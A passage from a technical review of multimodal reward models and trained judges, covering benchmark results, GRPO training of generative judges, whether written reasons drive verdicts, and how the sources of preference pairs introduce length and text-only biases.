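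| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.0% | 61.4% | 72.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.7% | 64.7% | 65.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.9% | 67.1% | 73.3% | 79.0% |

The prompted model scores higher in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the 4B head on Multimodal RewardBench, where 95.1% on the social-bias pairs raises its overall score. Two teams produced the figures, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

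### Equal benchmark scores from different heads

Those social-bias pairs form the benchmark's safety column and are a poor measure of these heads. The 2B head got nearly all of them right and the 8B head few, because the 2B head tends to score shorter answers higher and the 8B head longer ones. In heads from the search for the best layer, the correlation between score and answer length was −0.57 at 2B and +0.44 at 8B, although both sizes used the same kinds of altered captions.

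The loss allows the head to score captions partly by their length. During training, the head compares each good caption with an altered copy of it and with altered captions of other images in the same batch. A caption and its altered copy are often the same length, so those comparisons don't determine how much length should count. Captions of different images differ in length arbitrarily, and the head learns whatever weight happens to fit those differences. Neither the 2B head nor the 8B head had learned anything about social bias, but a developer who looked only at the safety column would conclude that the 2B head was nearly perfect and the 8B head dangerous.

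A second experiment found a similar problem that the overall scores did not show. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a 2B head on each of two sets of 15,000 altered captions, divided by whether CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, detected the change. The heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five Multimodal RewardBench categories. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs they scored 72.0% and 78.4%, but on its reasoning pairs the order was reversed, at 63.4% and 56.8%.

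With 749 hallucination pairs, the first gap is unlikely to be due to which pairs happened to be chosen, though much of the second could be. The difference between the two training sets is less clear than the description suggests. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of the pairs the change came after that point. The pairs CLIP missed came from this group, so the two heads may differ because one trained on late changes and the other on earlier ones.

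Eisenstein and colleagues had seen something similar in text. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same labels, varying only the random seeds. Within each group, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two models with different pre-training seeds picked different best responses from 16 candidates more than half the time, in both summarisation and dialogue. Many ways of scoring fit the same preference pairs, and a benchmark built from similar pairs can't distinguish between them.

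### Choosing among a policy's own outputs

Li, Fan and colleagues then used the heads for best-of-N selection. Qwen3-VL-2B and 8B each wrote 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts. Each prompt was either a caption request or a question with a checkable answer. For captions, they measured how many mentioned an object that wasn't in the image.

The heads trained on altered captions didn't help with captioning. When a policy wrote a single caption by always taking the most likely next token, 34.6% to 40.2% of its captions mentioned an absent object, depending on the policy and the set of prompts. When the 8B head chose from 16 captions, the rate was slightly higher, at 37.6% to 41.4%. Perfect choices would have lowered it to between 5.6% and 9.4%, so the head often missed good captions that were available.

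To find out why, the researchers added altered copies of the policy's captions to the 16. Every scorer ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. The heads could detect that a caption was worse after a fact was changed, but they could not identify the most accurate of 16 independently written captions. Those captions differ in many ways at once, and a wrong fact changed a head's score by only a small amount compared with the ordinary spread of its scores.

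On two standard question sets, taking the most common of the 16 answers beat the head by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Unlike a judge's majority verdict, this vote counts the policy's own answers and needs no judge. It fails when the policy is confidently wrong. On 500 hard questions that a Claude model wrote about photographs, the 8B policy's vote was right 66.8% of the time. The 2B head's choices were right 77.6% of the time and the 8B head's 74.0%, although the 8B head had the higher score on VL-RewardBench. But choosing the answer to which an untrained 2B model assigned the highest likelihood was right 76.0% of the time. The difference between this and the better head was within chance, so training the head brought no measurable improvement.

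The researchers next replaced the altered captions with the policies' own errors. Automatic checks sorted the policies' earlier outputs into right and wrong by comparing the objects mentioned in captions with those known to be in the image, and the answers to questions with the correct answers. The researchers then retrained the 2B head on the resulting 3,462 pairs, each with a right and a wrong output for the same prompt.

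The new head cut the share of captions that mentioned objects absent from the image by 5.1 points compared with ordinary generation (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). A version that had never seen pairs from one of the two caption sets still improved by 4.1 points on that set. Although the new head was better at avoiding hallucinated captions, its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, and its accuracy on the benchmark's hallucination pairs fell from 76.9% to 68.8%.

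Both results make sense given the pairs each head was trained on. The benchmark pairs come from other models and often contain deliberately inserted errors, much like the altered captions. The policy makes different kinds of errors, and 70% of the new pairs concerned questions rather than captions.

The trade-off may not be general. According to the paper's abstract, the retrained head scored lower on every reward benchmark, but in the paper's results it scored 53.9% on the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, against 53.3% for the head it replaced. At 4B, a head first trained on the altered captions gained one point on VL-RewardBench, reaching 69.0%, after further training on the policy's errors. The caption result also has a weakness, because the same object check supplied the training labels and measured the improvement. The head may therefore have learned to prefer captions that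 mention fewer objects.

The method also worked on generated images. Alibaba's Qwen-Image made 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked them for the right objects in the right number, colour and place. A picture chosen at random passed 76.5% of the time. A head trained on captions did 6.5 points worse than random, while an 8B head trained on 3,000 checked pairs of images did 5.4 points better (confidence interval 0.5 to 10.3). CLIP, with no extra training, did 3.0 points better than random.

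Using the heads to train the policy helped less. After one round of DPO on pairs picked by the 8B altered-caption head, the share of the 2B policy's captions that mentioned absent objects fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. It fell to 41.4% with pairs chosen by the automatic checks and to 41.2% with pairs chosen at random, so much of the improvement did not depend on how the pairs were chosen. Training on the head's pairs also shortened captions by about 7%, which leaves less room for mistakes.

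### What an untrained model already contains

A head with a few thousand parameters could not have learned to interpret images, so when the head on the 32B model picks the caption without the error, the frozen model's hidden states must already represent the difference. A model can have the relevant information and still not use it in its verdict, which fits the earlier finding that some untrained judges' verdicts barely change when a black square replaces the image.

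A model's measured accuracy as a judge depends on how its judgment is obtained. Untrained Qwen3-VL models do much better on VL-RewardBench when prompted for a verdict than when researchers compare the likelihoods they assign to the two answers. With the same 4B weights, the linear head came within two points of the prompted verdict. A low score for an untrained judge can therefore mean that the method failed to extract information the model contained. The head also outperformed the likelihood method on GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another developer, scoring 69.2% on Multimodal RewardBench compared with 56.5%.

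Training the whole language model doesn't always give much better results than training only a scoring head on a frozen backbone. In tests by Li, Fan and colleagues on the 2B backbone, a head trained on 15,000 altered captions scored 68.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, while a language model fully trained on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V scored 68.6%. But a head trained on the RLAIF-V pairs with the backbone frozen scored only 57.7%, so getting a similar result from those pairs required training the backbone too. The altered captions were more than twice as long as the RLAIF-V answers, which gave the head more text to learn from.

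The backbones are Qwen3-VL's Instruct versions, so they may have learned human preferences when their developer trained them to follow instructions, rather than working them out by themselves. The evidence is strongest for errors of fact. On general requests, where people weigh helpfulness and style as well as accuracy, the heads trained on altered captions scored between 42% and 48% at every size of Qwen3-VL.

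A developer with a few labelled examples can try another way to reach the same information. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that uses at most 130 examples. The method records the output of the model's attention heads, which pass information between tokens. It then searches for the heads most useful for judging and edits their output when the model evaluates a new answer. The backbone's weights don't change, so the developer can switch the judge off and return to the original model.

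## Training a model to write its judgement

A trained generative judge keeps the word-predicting layer that a scalar reward model replaces. Developers train it to write a verdict, usually with reasons. Recent judges mostly go through two stages of training. The model first imitates judgements that a stronger model wrote. It then writes its own, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones whose verdict matches the preference label.

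### One pair through both stages

Suppose the motorcycle pair is in the training data, with the invented woman as answer 1 and the correct answer as answer 2. For the imitation stage, a model such as GPT-4o receives the photograph, the question and both answers, and writes a judgement. It might point out that the seat is empty and that answer 1 invents a rider, and then finish with "2". That matches the label, so the developer keeps the text as an example to imitate. The loss is

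loss = −Σ log p(token *i* | photograph, question, both answers, tokens before *i*)

where the sum runs over every token of the judgement. This is the ordinary loss for teaching a model to follow instructions, and it gives the verdict no special weight. In a judgement of 150 tokens, the token that names the winner is one term among 150, so the model probably learns more about how to lay out and phrase a judgement than about which answer is better.

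In the second stage, the judge takes the place of the policy. It writes several judgements of the same pair, often eight, and a program marks each one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, add two marks together:

reward = (1 if the verdict matches the label) + (1 if the format is right)

Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, as in RLHF. The reward comes from the label, so this stage needs no separate reward model.

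If all eight judgements have the right format, and six correctly choose answer 2 while two choose answer 1, the six each get a reward of 2 and the other two get 1. The mean reward is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each correct judgement an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then makes the whole text of the six correct judgements more likely, including the reasons. If all eight had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the judge would have learned nothing from the pair, which is why developers tend to save hard pairs for this stage.

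### Judges trained by imitation alone

The first open judges of this kind used only the imitation stage. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) assembled 113,000 examples for *LLaVA-Critic*. About 73,000 contain a score for a single answer, and 40,000 contain a comparison of two. For the single answers, GPT-4o wrote both the scores and the justifications. The pairs already had preference labels, so it wrote only reasons that fitted them.

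Training raised the 7B LLaVA-OneVision model's agreement with people on the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs without ties from 55.0% to 68.9%, but raised the 72B model's only from 70.1% to 71.5%. The 72B model gained more on single scores, where its correlation with human scores rose from 0.29 to 0.39. Before training, LLaVA-OneVision often gave the same score to everything.

Li, Wei and colleagues tested the 7B judge on the VL-RewardBench pairs for which they could extract scores. It reached 52.9% when it scored each answer separately, 14.7 points above its base model, and 47.4% when it compared the two directly, a gain of 9.2 points. Separate scoring did better on hallucination pairs, and direct comparison did better on reasoning.

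Training may explain little of the difference between the gains of 14.7 and 9.2 points. Subtracting each gain from its result gives the same starting score, 38.2%, so the researchers apparently measured both gains from the same base-model result. The larger gain would then include the effect of switching to separate scores, which greatly helped some untrained judges in the test described earlier. A related version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B was also used to help select the benchmark's hard pairs, so almost any training that changed the model's behaviour could have raised its score towards 50%.

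In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7B base model to create UnifiedReward, using 236,000 examples covering answers about images and videos as well as generated images and videos. Training raised the model's overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 29.6% to 66.1%. A version trained only on generated videos, which the benchmark doesn't contain, still reached 36.0%.

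This can't explain most of the gain, because 66.1% is well above chance. A version trained only on answers about images reached 47.4%, and repeating its data to match the full version's number of training steps raised that to 49.0%. The researchers conclude that the tasks reinforce each other, but the full version also saw a greater variety of examples, which repetition doesn't correct for.

The backbone also mattered. With similar training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 77.7% and the 32B version reached 81.5%. UnifiedReward learned mainly to give verdicts and wrote reasons only where its training data included them, so a judge can score well on this benchmark without long reasoning or reinforcement learning.

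### A critique followed by a score

MM-RLHF-Reward, a 7B model from the team behind the MM-RLHF benchmark, is a hybrid that writes a critique of one answer before a scoring head returns a number. Training uses an imitation loss on the critique and a preference loss on the score. *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model ordered every pair correctly in more than 60% of the MM-RLHF benchmark's examples but scored only 50.2% on VL-RewardBench. The paper attributes the difference to training data that closely resembles the MM-RLHF benchmark.

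Like a scalar reward model, this design suits GRPO and has no position bias, but it can't compare the two answers while writing. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that their own judge did better after imitation alone, and suggest direct comparison was the main reason.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested each stage separately. They had a model write flawed versions of good answers to visual questions, so they knew which answer was best without new labelling. The judge chose among two to four candidate answers. The table gives overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

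| Judge | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR. Judge 3B | 69.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| MR. Judge 7B | 70.3% | 72.7% | 75.5% |

Gaps of two or three points are close to what chance can produce on 1,250 pairs, but the order is the same at both sizes. Reinforcement learning works without the imitation stage, although the researchers saw little re-checking in the resulting judgements. They think this is because the backbone's earlier instruction training left its outputs too uniform for reinforcement learning to explore.

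After learning to imitate long reasoning, the judge began repeating itself or failing to finish, and its rate of correctly formatted replies stopped improving. Giving no reward to judgements over a length limit of 1,024 fixed this.

Wang, Li and colleagues split the imitation stage in two for UnifiedReward-Think, the reasoning version of UnifiedReward. The model first imitated 5,000 of GPT-4o's judgements, all about generated images. It then judged a much larger set of pairs, and the researchers trained it on its own correct judgements. They then used GRPO to train it on the pairs it had got wrong. The table gives macro averages on VL-RewardBench and accuracy on the video pairs, excluding ties, in GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of generated images and videos.

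| Version | VL-RewardBench | Generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, before the new training | 66.6% | 77.2% |
| After imitating GPT-4o | 66.0% | 75.3% |
| After imitating its own correct judgements | 69.3% | 78.9% |
| After GRPO | 72.3% | 82.3% |
| Finished judge, asked for the verdict only | 71.3% | 81.6% |
| GRPO on the original model, without written reasons | 67.4% | 78.4% |

Training the model to imitate GPT-4o slightly lowered both scores, which would be expected if this stage taught it little more than the form of a judgement. The improvement came from the later stages.

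The strongest evidence for reinforcement learning comes from a test in a format the judge was not trained on. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B on six yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether an image matches its caption, is unsafe or looks natural. They measured performance with macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses and gives "yes" and "no" equal weight.

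On the six tasks themselves, the untrained model averaged 67.3. A judge trained by imitation on all six tasks averaged 79.9, about the same as MT-RL-Judge, which learned all six by reinforcement learning and averaged 79.7. When each task had its own judge, reinforcement learning did better than imitation, averaging 79.9 against 78.2. One judge can therefore replace six specialists with little loss of accuracy.

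Wu and colleagues then asked the judges to choose between two images, a format absent from the training data.

| Judge | Which image matches the caption | Which image is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Imitation on six tasks | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| MT-RL-Judge | 60.6 | 82.2 |

The imitation judge had learned to recognise unsafe images one at a time, but it did far worse than the untrained model when given two. MT-RL-Judge was able to apply its safety training to pairs, though it barely improved on captions. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between the judges to reinforcement learning. But MT-RL-Judge also wrote out its reasoning, while the imitation judge learned from labels alone, so the reasoning may explain some of the difference. A developer who plans to use a trained judge on a new format should first test it against the untrained backbone.

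### Keeping the training stable

Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained R1-Reward from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200,000 preference pairs. After the imitation stage, they applied reinforcement learning to the pairs on which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had failed three times. With Reinforce++, a standard algorithm related to PPO, training collapsed after about 150 steps and the judge produced garbled text. They traced the collapse to two numerical problems.

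Algorithms in this family multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the updated judge to its probability under the previous version. They limit this ratio to keep each update small, but the limit doesn't apply when the advantage is negative and the token has become much more likely. In the researchers' example, a token's log-probability rises from −10 to −0.1, so the ratio is about 20,000 and that one token dominates the update. Their version, StableReinforce, caps the ratio at 1,000 before using it in the calculation.

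The other problem arises once the judge is nearly always right. If 255 of the 256 judgements in a batch get a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, standardising the rewards gives the wrong judgement an advantage of about −16 and each of the others about +0.06. StableReinforce discards any advantage more than three standard deviations from the mean, which in this example keeps training stable by ignoring the only mistake in the batch.

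R1-Reward scored 71.9% overall on VL-RewardBench and 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench. The Multimodal RewardBench score is better evidence, because some of R1-Reward's training pairs came from four of the five datasets that supplied VL-RewardBench's filtered pairs. Reinforcement learning made the judgements about 15% shorter than the base model's.

Majority voting helped these trained judges more than it helped untrained ones. With 15 votes, R1-Reward's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose to 76.5%, and MR. Judge 7B went from 75.5% to 79.5% with ten. For nearly every pair, at least one of R1-Reward's 15 judgements was correct. Zhang, Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could learn to classify every pair, but it isn't evidence of skill, because tossing a coin 15 times would also give at least one correct answer for more than 99.99% of pairs.

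### Learning to judge from text first

Preference pairs with images are scarce, while text-only pairs are plentiful. MSRL, from Wang, Huo and colleagues, uses the text pairs for most of the reinforcement learning and moves to images in steps:

1. The judge imitates 40,000 written judgements of text and then practises on 400,000 text-only preference pairs. The image encoder stays frozen.
2. It practises on 20,000 multimodal pairs in which captions by GPT-5 replace the images and videos. It then learns to reach the same judgements from the images themselves, writing its own caption first.
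3. It practises on 20,000 pairs with the original images and videos.

With InternVL3.5-8B as the backbone, MSRL scored a macro average of 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for an ordinary generative judge trained on the same multimodal pairs. Leaving out the text stage lowered the score to 68.8%, the largest drop from removing any single part. Leaving out the final stage, which trains the judge on labelled pairs with images, lowered it only to 72.6%, so the judge had learned most of its skill before that stage.

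Text training helped the 8B model least with hallucinations, as one might expect, since a judge has to look for those in the image. The model gained 3.7 points on hallucination pairs and 18.2 on general requests. The 4B model showed the opposite pattern, with gains of 15.1 and 5.8 points. The general category has only 183 pairs, and each result seems to come from a single training run, so the evidence doesn't settle which skills carry over from text.

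### Choosing pairs by the judge's certainty

Hard pairs saved for reinforcement learning will include more wrong labels than usual, because GPT-4o can fail three times on a pair either because the pair is difficult or because its label is wrong. In *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 17,000 such pairs and tried to remove the mislabelled ones without looking at the labels.

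The researchers used entropy, a measure of how spread out the judge's probabilities are. A judge that gives 99% to one answer and 1% to the other has an entropy of 0.06, and one that splits them evenly has 0.69. On a set of 80,000 pairs, the judge was less accurate when entropy was higher. The researchers kept the 2,500 pairs with the lowest entropy at the verdict token and presented them from most to least certain.

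| Training, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VL-RewardBench, overall |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3% |
| + reinforcement learning on all 17,000 pairs | 71.4% |
| + reinforcement learning on 2,500 random pairs | 69.8% |
| + reinforcement learning on the 2,500 most certain pairs | 71.1% |
| + the same 2,500 pairs, in order of certainty | 77.2% |

Training on a selected 15% of the data matched training on the full set, and the ordering brought the large gain. Nearly all of that gain over the full set came from the reasoning category, which rose from 68.8% to 88.3%. The hallucination category stayed at 76.5%, so the main benefit for reducing hallucinations was needing fewer pairs.

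The 77.2% is probably a little high, because the researchers compared several ways of measuring entropy on VL-RewardBench itself and reported the best result. The finished judge also beat R1-Reward on the other two benchmarks, by 2.1 points on Multimodal RewardBench and 5.3 on MM-RLHF.

### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

A judge's written reasons help only if they influence its verdict, even though they make it look easier to check than a judge that returns only a number. They cannot influence the verdict if the judge writes it first, as in LLaVA-Critic's training pairs. One example compares two descriptions of a small train with four red cars. The model judgement first declares the second description better, then explains that the first wrongly counted six cars.

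Writing the reasons first allows them to influence the verdict but doesn't guarantee that they will. During R1-Reward's training, the judge sometimes wrote that the second response was better and then gave "1" as its verdict. The reasoning a judge learns from may also have been written to justify a known answer. Pi and colleagues gave a text-only reasoning model a description of the image and a hint about which candidate was best, and later had another model delete every mention of the hint. Yang, Huang and colleagues avoided this by having a stronger model judge each pair without the label and dropping any pair on which the model failed three times.

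The most direct measurement comes from UnifiedReward-Think. When Wang, Li and colleagues asked the trained judge for only a verdict, its score fell from 72.3% to 71.3% on VL-RewardBench and from 82.3% to 81.6% on generated videos. In most cases, then, the judge could reach the right verdict without writing anything first.

Training without written reasons raised the original model only from 66.6% to 67.4%. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that learning to reason also improves the verdicts a judge gives directly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the version without reasons went straight to GRPO and skipped both imitation stages, one of which alone added about three points.

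The gains from voting suggest that the written reasons have some effect on the verdict. If the verdict were fixed before the judge began to write, repeated judgements of a pair would nearly always agree, and voting would change little. But the verdicts might vary by chance, regardless of the reasons. A better test would be to insert a false statement, such as that the motorcycle has a rider, into a finished analysis and see whether the verdict changed.

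### Right verdicts with faulty reasons

A judge that reasons badly will still pick the better of two answers about half the time. If the reward depends only on the verdict, training then reinforces the bad reasoning along with the correct choice. Zhang, Lu and colleagues warn that the judge may stop using its reasoning to reach a verdict and fill the space with repetition or noise.

They responded by having Qwen2.5-VL-7B check whether each judgement's reasons agreed with its verdict:

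reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term is 1 or 0. Consistency counts only when the verdict is right, because otherwise the judge could earn reward by arguing coherently for the wrong answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues use the same formula but set consistency to −1 when the reasons don't support a correct verdict. The table shows the reward under each of the three rules for judgements in the right format.

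| Judgement | Verdict and format only | R1-Reward | Entropy-guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, true reasons that support it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right verdict, reasons that favour the other answer | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Right verdict, false reasons that support it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under R1-Reward's rule, a judgement that contradicts itself still receives three times the reward of a wrong one. Training encourages such a judgement only when its reward is above the batch average. If half the judgements are sound, a quarter contradict themselves and a quarter are wrong, the average reward is 1.5, which is also the reward for a contradictory judgement, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The stricter penalty puts contradictory judgements below average, so training discourages them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that removing the consistency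 reward led to significant hallucination in the judgements and made results unstable.

None of the three rules penalizes false reasons that happen to support the right verdict. A judge could reject the answer about the woman because it wrongly states that a man is on the motorcycle, choose the correct answer, and receive the full reward. Training would then make it more likely to describe riders who aren't there, which is the error it is supposed to detect in the policy's answers.

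Wang, Li and colleagues argue that their format prevents this. Their judge scores each output on several dimensions and adds up the scores, so they take a correct total as evidence that the steps behind it are sound. The addition ties the verdict to the scores, but the scores themselves can still be wrong. A judge that made up its scores and added them correctly would still pick the better output about half the time. To reward true reasons, a developer would need something to check them against, such as a list of the objects in each image, and preference labels don't provide that.

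## Where the training pairs come from

Scalar reward models and trained generative judges both learn from preference pairs, so faults in the pairs can become faults in the reward. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) distinguishes two ways of making a pair. A labeller can rank existing model answers, or someone can start with a single answer and either correct it to get a better version or corrupt it to get a worse one. For the motorcycle photograph, a labeller might compare two answers and reject the one about a woman. Alternatively, an annotator might delete the woman from that answer, or a program might add her to a correct one.

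### Pairs labelled by people

Most human-labelled datasets are small, but the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists 120,000 examples for MM-RLHF, many times more than for RLHF-V or LLaVA-RLHF.

To build MM-RLHF, Zhang, Yu and colleagues grouped 10 million examples by image similarity and drew about 30,000 questions from across the groups. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked them, and noted their reasons. Questions with long answers took six to eight minutes each. If all the answers were equally bad, the annotator wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, the annotator put an error into one. Even this dataset therefore contains some constructed pairs.

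The researchers give examples where people labelled better than GPT-4o. One geometry question asks for the length of a side but doesn't give enough information to work it out. GPT-4o gave first place to an answer that attempted the calculation anyway, while the human annotators noted that the question had no solution. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often GPT-4o fails this way.

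People also disagree with one another. *VLFeedback* reports that human annotators agreed 76% of the time in a test on 200 pairs. If all pairs were equally hard and people made mistakes independently, that rate would mean each person was right about 86% of the time.

The choice of models that write the answers can bias human labels. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, point out that MM-RLHF's answers come from a fixed set of models, so the chosen answer often comes from a stronger model. A reward model can then learn to recognise that model's style.

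RLHF-V largely avoids this because Yu, Yao and colleagues had people edit the answers. The edited answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrections, and the rest of the text is unchanged. But length still hints at which answer is better, since the better answer was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs, according to *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025).

### Pairs labelled by other models

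VLFeedback, the Silkie project's dataset, contains 399,400 pairs. A pool of 12 models produced the answers, and GPT-4V rated four answers on the project's three criteria in a single call. Its preferences matched people's on 76% of the 200 test pairs, and people matched each other at the same rate. Some of the disagreements occurred because GPT-4V misread the image.

GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models that wrote answers. It rated its own answers 4.70 out of 5 on average, and those of the next-best model 3.95. Much of that lead was probably deserved, since GPT-4V was far stronger than the open models of 2023, but some of it may be self-preference. Either way, the winning answers in the dataset are disproportionately in GPT-4V's style.

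Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, gave the labeller an easier task:

1. One model writes several answers to the same prompt, so that style doesn't reveal which is better.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question, such as "Is a woman sitting on the motorcycle?", and an open multimodal model gives the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
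4. The answer with fewer rejected claims wins.

They also dropped pairs until the better and worse answers differed in length by less than one word on average.

When the 34B model LLaVA-NeXT labelled answers by checking their claims, people agreed with 96.7% of its pairs. When it rated whole answers instead, agreement was 66.7%. A 12B labeller that checked claims reached 90.0%, so making the task easier mattered more than using a larger model. VLFeedback's pairs scored 92.3% on this test, well above the 76% in its own paper, because here people only had to judge the chosen answer to be at least as good as the other. The first three percentages, from RLAIF-V, match 29, 20 and 27 out of 30, so the sample may have been very small.

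This method compares answers only by the number of errors, so a short, dull answer with no mistakes beats a much more useful one with a single mistake. All errors count equally, whether the answer gets a colour wrong or invents a person.

### Pairs made by inserting errors

POVID is a dataset of about 17,000 pairs, each made by inserting hallucinations into a good answer. Its labels should rarely be wrong, because the altered version is worse by design. The label-free scoring head described earlier was also trained on pairs of this kind, made by altering captions.

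The weakness is that insertions leave traces in the text. Li, Wen and colleagues found that POVID's altered answers often describe things the question didn't ask about. A reward model can score an answer lower for its irrelevant description without using the image. Length is also a clue, but in the opposite direction from RLHF-V, since the better answer is longer in only 31.5% of POVID's pairs.

### Judging from the text alone

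To measure how much such clues matter, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a scalar reward model built on InternVL2-8B on each of three datasets. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from all three datasets.

| Training set | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

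The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on pairs from the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on pairs from the others. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID pairs and slightly below chance on RLHF-V pairs. The amount of data doesn't explain the differences. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on the full 79,000.

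When the researchers removed the images from the test pairs, accuracy on each model's own dataset fell by only one to five points. Models trained and tested without images did almost as well, at 85.4% on VLFeedback, 99.5% on POVID and 85.5% on RLHF-V.

Some judging from text is legitimate, because an answer can be recognizably unclear or off topic without the image. Relying on text becomes a problem when a textual pattern holds only in the training data. Li, Wen and colleagues therefore divided the unfamiliar test pairs into those the text-only models got right and those they got wrong. The ordinary reward models, which did see the images, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group. Some of those pairs may be harder or mislabelled, but a gap this large suggests that the ordinary models also relied heavily on text.

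Their remedy is to train a text-only copy alongside the reward model and multiply the reward model's loss on each pair by

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + reward model's loss)

Suppose the reward model's loss on the motorcycle pair is 0.37. If the text-only copy easily gets the pair right, with a loss of 0.02, the weight is 0.05. If the copy gets it wrong, with a loss of 1.17, the weight is 0.76. Pairs that require the image therefore count for more. The developer discards the text-only copy after training, so the reward model takes no more compute to run.

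This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. The 2B and 4B backbones gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. A text-only model also fails on mislabelled pairs, so the method risks giving them more weight than easy, correctly labelled ones.

### BaseReward's tests of one dataset at a time

Before choosing BaseReward's training data, Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 11 datasets. The table shows nine of them. R1-Reward's training set includes MM-RLHF, VLFeedback and RLHF-V.

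| Training set | Pairs | VL-RewardBench, average | VL-RewardBench, hallucination | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 73.2% | 92.4% | 65.3% |
| MMPR v1.2 | 2 million | 78.7% | 95.5% | 69.8% |
| R1-Reward's set | 200,000 | 75.6% | 78.4% | 67.9% |
| MMIF | 22,000 | 43.2% | – | 37.0% |
| Omni-Align | 120,000 | 46.0% | – | 30.4% |
| SHP (text only) | 348,000 | 35.9% | – | 55.9% |
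| Tulu-3 (text only) | 65,000 | 55.1% | 60.4% | 70.1% |
| Olmo-2 (text only) | 378,000 | 59.8% | 57.6% | 71.4% |
| Ultra-Hard (text only) | 63,000 | 56.1% | 62.6% | 68.4% |

Some scores differ between the paper's tables. R1-Reward's set scores 61.7% on Multimodal RewardBench in one table and 67.9% in another, and only the second figure matches its category scores. The VL-RewardBench averages for the text-only sets also differ. Olmo-2, for example, averages 59.8% in the summary and 65.0% in the breakdown. In the breakdown, every text-only set's reasoning score equals the mean of its other two category scores. That looks like a spreadsheet error, so the table above uses the summary averages and omits reasoning.

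Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out a similar mismatch in the results of the finished BaseReward model. Its VL-RewardBench scores would average about 86% if weighted by the number of pairs in each category, but the paper gives 82.2%.

RLAIF-V's 92.4% on hallucination pairs makes sense because its labels are entirely about factual errors, though overlap with the benchmark inflates the figure. The model scored 55.4% on reasoning, so it probably wouldn't be much use for judging reasoning.

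Multimodal RewardBench has no filter for hard pairs, so scores of 30% and 37% mean that training on Omni-Align and MMIF taught preferences that were usually wrong there. The cause may be a textual pattern that marks the preferred answer in one dataset and the rejected answer in another, as length does between POVID and RLHF-V. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe MMIF and SHP as offering limited benefit, which understates how poor the MMIF result is on this benchmark.

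More surprisingly, the text-only sets Olmo-2 and Tulu-3 produced higher scores on Multimodal RewardBench than any of the multimodal sets. The paper attributes this to their safety and mathematics content. But R1-Reward's set did better on mathematics than any text-only set, and it fell behind mainly on the social-bias pairs, where it scored 38.2% and Olmo-2 scored 85.4%. Without those 508 pairs, R1-Reward's set would lead Olmo-2 by 71.5% to 69.7%.

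Text-only preferences still taught the model a good deal about judging image tasks, and it reached 83% to 86% accuracy on short visual questions. They didn't help much with hallucinations. Models trained on the three text-only sets with a hallucination score in the table reached 58% to 63%, while the same backbone scored 58.3% when prompted without training.

### Removing bias from the pairs

*DT2IT-MRM* tries to fix several of these problems at once. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started with questions that had reference answers and made pairs in four steps:

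1. A model drawn at random from a pool of six writes all the candidate answers to a question, which keeps their style similar.
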